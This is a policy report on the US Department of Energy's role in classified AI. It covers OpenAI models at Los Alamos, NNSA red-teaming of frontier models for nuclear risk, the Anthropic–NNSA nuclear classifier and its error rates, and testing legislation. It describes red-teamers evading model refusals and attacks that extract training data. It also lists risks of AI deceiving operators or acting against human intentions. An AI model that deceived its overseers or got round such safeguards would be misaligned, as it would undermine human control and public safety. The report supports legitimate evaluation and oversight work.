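By contrast, an ordinary commercial AI service sends the user's question over the internet to a company's data centre, where the company may store it and employees without clearances may be able to see it. US law restricts information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons to people with the right clearance, so a weapons scientist who pasted such information into a public chatbot would be disclosing it illegally, even if the company promised not to train on the conversation.

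Turk told the committee that DOE would "need to develop unique classified AI models, methodologies, and systems" to use AI in national defence without exposing secrets. The NNSA laboratories were already researching foundation models for detecting the spread of nuclear weapons, and Turk wrote that their AI work had cut some analysis of critical weapons materials from weeks to seconds.

One NNSA laboratory, which Turk didn't name, was also developing a "federated" system for all its data, at several levels of classification. A federated system keeps data in separate stores but lets people manage it through a common framework. Turk said the laboratory's system would place data close to the computers that process it and connect to other government systems. The difficult part is letting people combine information without showing them anything they are not cleared to see. A search system can check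 a user's permissions before it opens each document, but training a model on all the documents mixes their contents into its parameters, so access can no longer be controlled document by document.

Kaushik supported classified models but warned in 2023 that such a model could give adversaries "a single point of attack". A spy could steal and query one model instead of having to break into many databases. Gleason's testimony also mentioned attacks that recover sensitive training data from a model. For many tasks, it is safer to run a model trained on unclassified data inside the enclave, where it can read classified documents only when an authorised user supplies them. The model's parameters then don't store the classified information, though the computer and its records still need protection.

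### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft would put o1, or another of its reasoning models, on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory also announced that Venado would move to a secure, classified network.

By the end of August a newer model, o3, was running on Venado. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three NNSA laboratories, share the machine, and their planned work includes studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said it was the first time OpenAI's reasoning models had been used for national security on a government computer of this kind. When Los Alamos announced that o3 was running, it did not say that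 anyone had trained the model further on weapons data.

OpenAI and Google later signed separate agreements to join the Genesis Mission, in December 2025, according to *Genesis Mission datasets*, a page on Thompson's website. Wilkinson reported that the $2.5 billion industry has committed to the mission consists of computing, access to models, tokens (prepaid use of a company's models) and other contributions. Stevens had said that such prepaid use would not be enough.

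Los Alamos got a powerful model inside a closed facility without having to build one, because OpenAI had already trained it. The government provided the machine, the network and the cleared scientists. Gleason had described much the same division of labour in 2024, writing that the laboratories and industry each had "unique and essential ingredients". Such partnerships have largely removed the reason for the government to build its own model for general reasoning.

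Using a company's model on a closed network has some drawbacks. Someone has to bring in and approve each new version, and the laboratories depend on the company to keep offering them. They also still cannot trace all the training data. No company has much reason to build a model for plutonium measurements that only a few hundred people may ever see. The Genesis Mission still plans to train scientific foundation models on federal data, which makes most sense for specialised work of this kind.

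### The "Los Alamos Club"

Barrasso objected that China might steal whatever the laboratories built. In 2024 he told the committee that a branch of Chinese intelligence with about 100,000 agents kept the laboratories under constant surveillance. He also entered into the record *The Los Alamos Club*, a 2022 report by the company Strider Technologies. He said the report found that the Chinese Communist Party had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals working at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021, and that researchers who returned to China had helped advance key military technologies.

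Barrasso had gone further while questioning Turk in 2023, saying 162 Chinese nationals "actually stole sensitive research material". The report's subtitle describes China recruiting scientists, not scientists stealing material. A scientist can take valuable expertise home without stealing a document, which may do as much damage and be much harder to prosecute. Barrasso also said more than 4,000 Chinese nationals without US residency worked at the laboratories as of 2021, though he believed most were acting in good faith.

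Barrasso's other evidence was a review of counterintelligence at the laboratories, which Congress ordered in 2020 and DOE hired MITRE, a government contractor, to carry out. Barrasso said MITRE delivered an unclassified report in April 2023, after which the Secretary of Energy classified it and reassigned the department's head of intelligence without explanation. DOE refused his request to declassify the report. He suspected that the department was hiding its failures. That is possible, but DOE would also have reason to keep a list of weak points in the laboratories' defences from China, and the hearing didn't establish which explanation is right.

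Barrasso then asked Fu why DOE still collaborated with researchers at the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with close military ties. Fu replied that DOE, "as a government agency", had no ongoing bilateral cooperation with them, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's record. The answer was narrower than the question, because individual scientists can work together without an agreement between institutions. Fu added that DOE screens foreign nationals before giving them access, bans its researchers from foreign governments' talent-recruitment programmes, and uses a "science and technology risk matrix" to help decide who works on what.

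Turk had explained the matrix to the committee in 2023. It ranks technologies by sensitivity, including some that neither classification nor export controls cover, and DOE adds protections for the most sensitive. AI is one of its six areas, and the department updates the list every year. Anna Puglisi, a former national counterintelligence officer, thought the matrix useful because different research carries different risks, but she warned that American defences still focused on Soviet-style intelligence officers and direct military uses, while China sought know-how at ever earlier stages of research. The matrix does little about people who leave. When Hoeven asked about them, Fu acknowledged that "we can't control where people go".

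Kaushik took a position between Fu and Barrasso. He said DOE was ahead of other agencies on research security, but that no researcher with federal funding should collaborate with the Seven Sons. He also said that a risk matrix "cannot be a silver bullet" and that the government first had to decide which research should be open. He pointed to an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, where staff meet university researchers in a building outside the gate and do secure work inside it. He also wanted officials to show scientists evidence from real cases, since vague warnings rarely persuade them.

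Kaushik opposed a general ban on Chinese researchers. He cited an estimate by Bill Evanina, a former US counterintelligence chief, that about one in a thousand of the 350,000 Chinese students who come to the country each year acts in bad faith, and he argued for removing those students without shutting out the rest. A ban would badly hurt AI research. Kaushik said that 59% of top-tier AI researchers work in the United States, but only about a fifth of those took their first degree there.

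Working with companies doesn't remove the danger either. As an example of AI theft, Barrasso cited a former Google engineer whom prosecutors had charged with stealing software that runs the company's AI supercomputers. Kaushik told the senators that existing policies did not adequately cover research that laboratories and universities do with companies, and called for new rules. Four months later, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement.

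## Testing frontier models for national-security risks

DOE wanted its supercomputers and data for building AI. It also offered to test models that companies had built, and this offer rested on knowledge that no company could buy. The argument has four steps:

1. Only people with secret knowledge can judge some of the dangers of AI.
2. AI companies don't have this knowledge.
3. NNSA does.
4. The national laboratories should therefore test frontier models.

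The first step is most convincing for nuclear weapons. If a chatbot gives a confident technical answer about a weapon, a tester who doesn't know the right answer can't tell a real secret from nonsense, and may raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The second step is what Turk meant when he wrote that industry "cannot be fully aware" of the threats. A company could hire former weapons scientists, but they aren't allowed to share the secrets they know. DOE has also long read the law on nuclear secrets as covering information that private people work out for themselves, so a company that tried to check the answers alone would run a legal risk. Hardly anyone disputes the third step.

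The steps leading to this broader conclusion show that NNSA should judge a model's answers to nuclear questions, but not that DOE should test for every other danger or decide which models companies may release. Stevens nevertheless offered DOE as a "trusted neutral party" for AI risk in general. He wanted the laboratories to assess other people's models, using AI and large computers to automate as much of the work as possible, and to make their techniques available to regulators, leaving others to make the rules.

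### How a nuclear test works

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to get harmful or faulty output from it. To test a model for nuclear risks, the company gives government testers access to it, preferably on a computer the testers control, because their questions alone could reveal to outsiders what weapons experts consider important. NNSA pairs nuclear experts, who know what to ask, with data scientists, who can repeat the questions many times, in different words and with known tricks for getting around the model's refusals.

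The experts then compare the answers with classified knowledge. They have to decide whether an answer is correct and whether it adds anything to what a determined person could find in a library. Turk testified that DOE was studying how much AI could shorten the time a country needs to develop a nuclear weapon, which may be a practical measure.

Telling the company which of the model's answers are right would confirm secrets, so the testers can instead report an overall level of concern or describe in general terms the kinds of conversation the company should block. The company then changes its safeguards, and the testers test the model again.

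A test like this is better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. If the experts obtain a correct and secret answer, the model can produce it, but if they fail, someone with more time or a new trick may still succeed.

### What Fu told the senators

In September 2024 John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked Fu how DOE worked with other agencies on AI safety, and mentioned the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Fu answered that DOE was working on a memorandum of understanding with the institute. She added that NNSA had been evaluating open and proprietary models "for some time now", and had taken up the issue before President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's record. Turk's testimony supports this. He wrote the month before the order that NNSA was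 working with industry to analyse model outputs and develop safeguards.

Fu later told Hoeven that the tests helped DOE understand how capable some models were "relative to each other". Such a ranking is useful, but it doesn't show whether any of the models is dangerous. Fu didn't name any model that NNSA had tested, and the hearing record contains no findings from the tests.

In written testimony, Fu also said that under FASST the laboratories would supply AISI with computing and "an independent ability to detect inflection points in model capabilities", meaning that the government could spot a sudden jump in ability without relying on the companies to report it. Congress never enacted FASST, so this remained a plan.

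Fu's account of the memorandum was out of date. The last official had signed the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) on 22 August, three weeks before the hearing, and the text names Fu as DOE's coordinator. She may have meant the work of carrying it out, or she may not have been free to announce it. The two departments had intended to announce the agreement within 30 days of signing but took 69, according to the date on the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

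### Who tests for what

The memorandum divides the work by type of danger and by secrecy.

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, DOE also tests | DOE |
| Cyber, autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | Nobody named |

Commerce also negotiates with companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments. DOE promised to share information about its computers, including classified cloud systems, and to do its best to let Commerce use them. The memorandum isn't legally binding and commits no money. It runs for five years, until August 2029, but either department can leave with 30 days' notice. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but the memorandum didn't lapse with it because its legal authority comes from older statutes.

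President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI directed NNSA to lead the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*.

On 20 November 2024 AISI announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it would chair. Ten of DOE's 17 laboratories joined, including all three NNSA laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). The other founding members came from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members planned to develop new tests and carry out red-teaming together. An update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* put membership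 at more than ten agencies in May 2026, but NIST gave no count of the models the taskforce had tested.

AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". CAISI kept much of the testing role. It was to lead unclassified evaluations, coordinate with DOE and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples did not include autonomy or loss of control, which the 2024 memorandum had assigned to Commerce.

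### The nuclear classifier

The most detailed public account of NNSA's work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic began working with NNSA in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. The two then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the classifier's announcement to 21 August 2025.

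NNSA drew up a list of warning signs to distinguish questions about building weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic see it, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. Testing the classifier was harder, because NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

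The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were right. These figures fit together only if about 73% of the prompts were concerning:

- 100% − 96.2% = 3.8% of all prompts wrongly labelled
- 100% − 94.8% = 5.2% of concerning prompts missed
- 3.8 ÷ 5.2 = 0.73

A set of 300 prompts would then contain only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations could, by chance, flag none of those 80.

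Even with a much lower error rate, most flags would be false alarms when dangerous conversations are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, then among a million conversations it would catch nine or ten concerning ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A person or another system would have to check the flags.

The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

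Anthropic's classifier is the best public evidence for DOE's argument, because people with secret knowledge wrote the warning signs and the company used them without learning the secrets. But Anthropic didn't compare the classifier with one built from public sources, so outsiders can't tell how much the secret knowledge added. The percentages measure how well the classifier spots suspicious questions, not how much Claude knows about weapons. Anthropic's announcement gave no findings from the year of red-teaming.

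### Two bills for a DOE testing programme

Manchin and Murkowski's Department of Energy AI Act would have written testing into law. As introduced, the U.S. Senate text told DOE to run a programme to evaluate and reduce AI risks, in consultation with Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and the heads of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA). DOE was to draw up a list of risks that covered at least seven abilities of AI systems:

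- producing information at a given classification level
- helping to produce nuclear weapons information
- helping to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, infrastructure or energy threats
- helping to write malware and mount other serious cyberattacks
- undermining public trust in AI or in national security
- deceiving a human operator or a computer system, or working against their goals
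- acting with little human involvement in ways that conflict with human intentions

NNSA's classified knowledge is relevant to perhaps three of these risks. The programme gave DOE no power to make companies hand over their models, so it would have depended on companies volunteering them. DOE would have had to report its findings to Congress every year, which is more than the public gets from the existing tests.

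Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who sat on the ENR Committee at the time of the 2024 hearing, went much further. On 29 September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such systems would have to join a DOE evaluation programme and hand over the code, training data and parameters on request. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

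DOE would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would include classified tests and red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. It would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days and prepare options for controlling superintelligence, up to and including nationalisation.

The bill would ban developers from releasing a model if they refuse to take part in the test or withhold material, but a company whose model did badly could still release it. The bill contains no funding. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee rather than the ENR Committee.

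### The 2026 framework

The Trump administration chose a voluntary system and gave a central role to the NSA, the electronic spying and code-breaking agency. On 2 June 2026, the president signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It called for a framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

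The NSA's director decides which models count. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and representatives of the Department of War, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. DOE is not on that list. The agencies told to design the framework included the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and NIST, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

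The laboratories may still take part through Commerce. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI access to their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), expected that the new assessments might build on CAISI's existing ones. If they do, CAISI could bring in the laboratories under the 2024 memorandum or through TRAINS, but it is unknown whether it will do so under the framework.

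*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework tests models for hacking ability. Hacking is the NSA's field, and knowledge of warheads is of little use in it.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it didn't release the document or say what measures testers would use or when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that by early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the missing details, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised the framework. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) confirmed that the White House had still not released the framework.

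It makes sense to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons hardly apply to the basic rules of testing, such as how a model comes to be covered and who sees the results.

### Should DOE be the tester?

Secrecy is also the main difficulty with NNSA's tests. Outsiders have to take NNSA's word that a model is safe, and a company can't easily dispute a finding that its model is dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country must not accept AI's high-stakes outputs wholly on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", a standard that could reasonably apply to the government's testers too.

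It would help to let other people with clearances check the work. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill calls for classified assessments by independent third parties and for blind evaluations, in which testers might not know whose model they are judging. The nuclear classifier shows that an agency can keep its warning signs secret while a company publishes error rates. NNSA could publish similar figures for its own tests, including how many models it has examined and how often two experts agree about an answer. These steps would not give the public full proof, but they would provide much more evidence than the senators received in 2024.

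Stevens's word "neutral" is harder to defend. DOE promotes AI through the Genesis Mission, which relies on large contributions from industry, and its weapons laboratories use OpenAI's models. A damaging test result could embarrass a partner that the department needs. Congress abolished DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1974 largely because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, though Turk held it up as part of a proud legacy. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation, and DOE later inherited much of the commission's other work.

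In DOE's favour, it sells no chatbot, and NNSA has a strong interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. NNSA is also a separate organisation within the department, though its head reports to the same Secretary of Energy as the officials who run Genesis. A conflict of interest would do less harm if DOE only judged the answers and another body decided what to do about them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a version of this. The laboratories would help several agencies set published hazard levels, modelled on DOE's categories for nuclear facilities, and independent examiners would check the companies' safeguards.

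DOE's expertise extends beyond nuclear weapons. Oak Ridge has experimented with malicious software, and the department is responsible for classified chemical and biological tests under the 2024 memorandum. But DOE's secret knowledge is a weaker reason to give it the testing outside the nuclear field. Much of what a biological attacker would need is practical skill or published science, which university biologists can judge as well. The danger in loss of control lies in how a model behaves, and testers can't look up the right answer in classified files. The laboratories may do good work on these problems, but they are not uniquely qualified to do it.

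Commerce and DOE could also compete. The memorandum lets both test for chemical and biological dangers, and Commerce has other partners. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge chemical risks, through a partnership with Commerce's centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (FedScoop's spelling suggests that the centre has changed its name again.) Some overlap is useful because two teams may find different faults, but companies will not want to negotiate access twice. The memorandum deals with this by leaving the negotiations to Commerce, so DOE's nuclear experts depend on another department for access to the models they are supposed to test.
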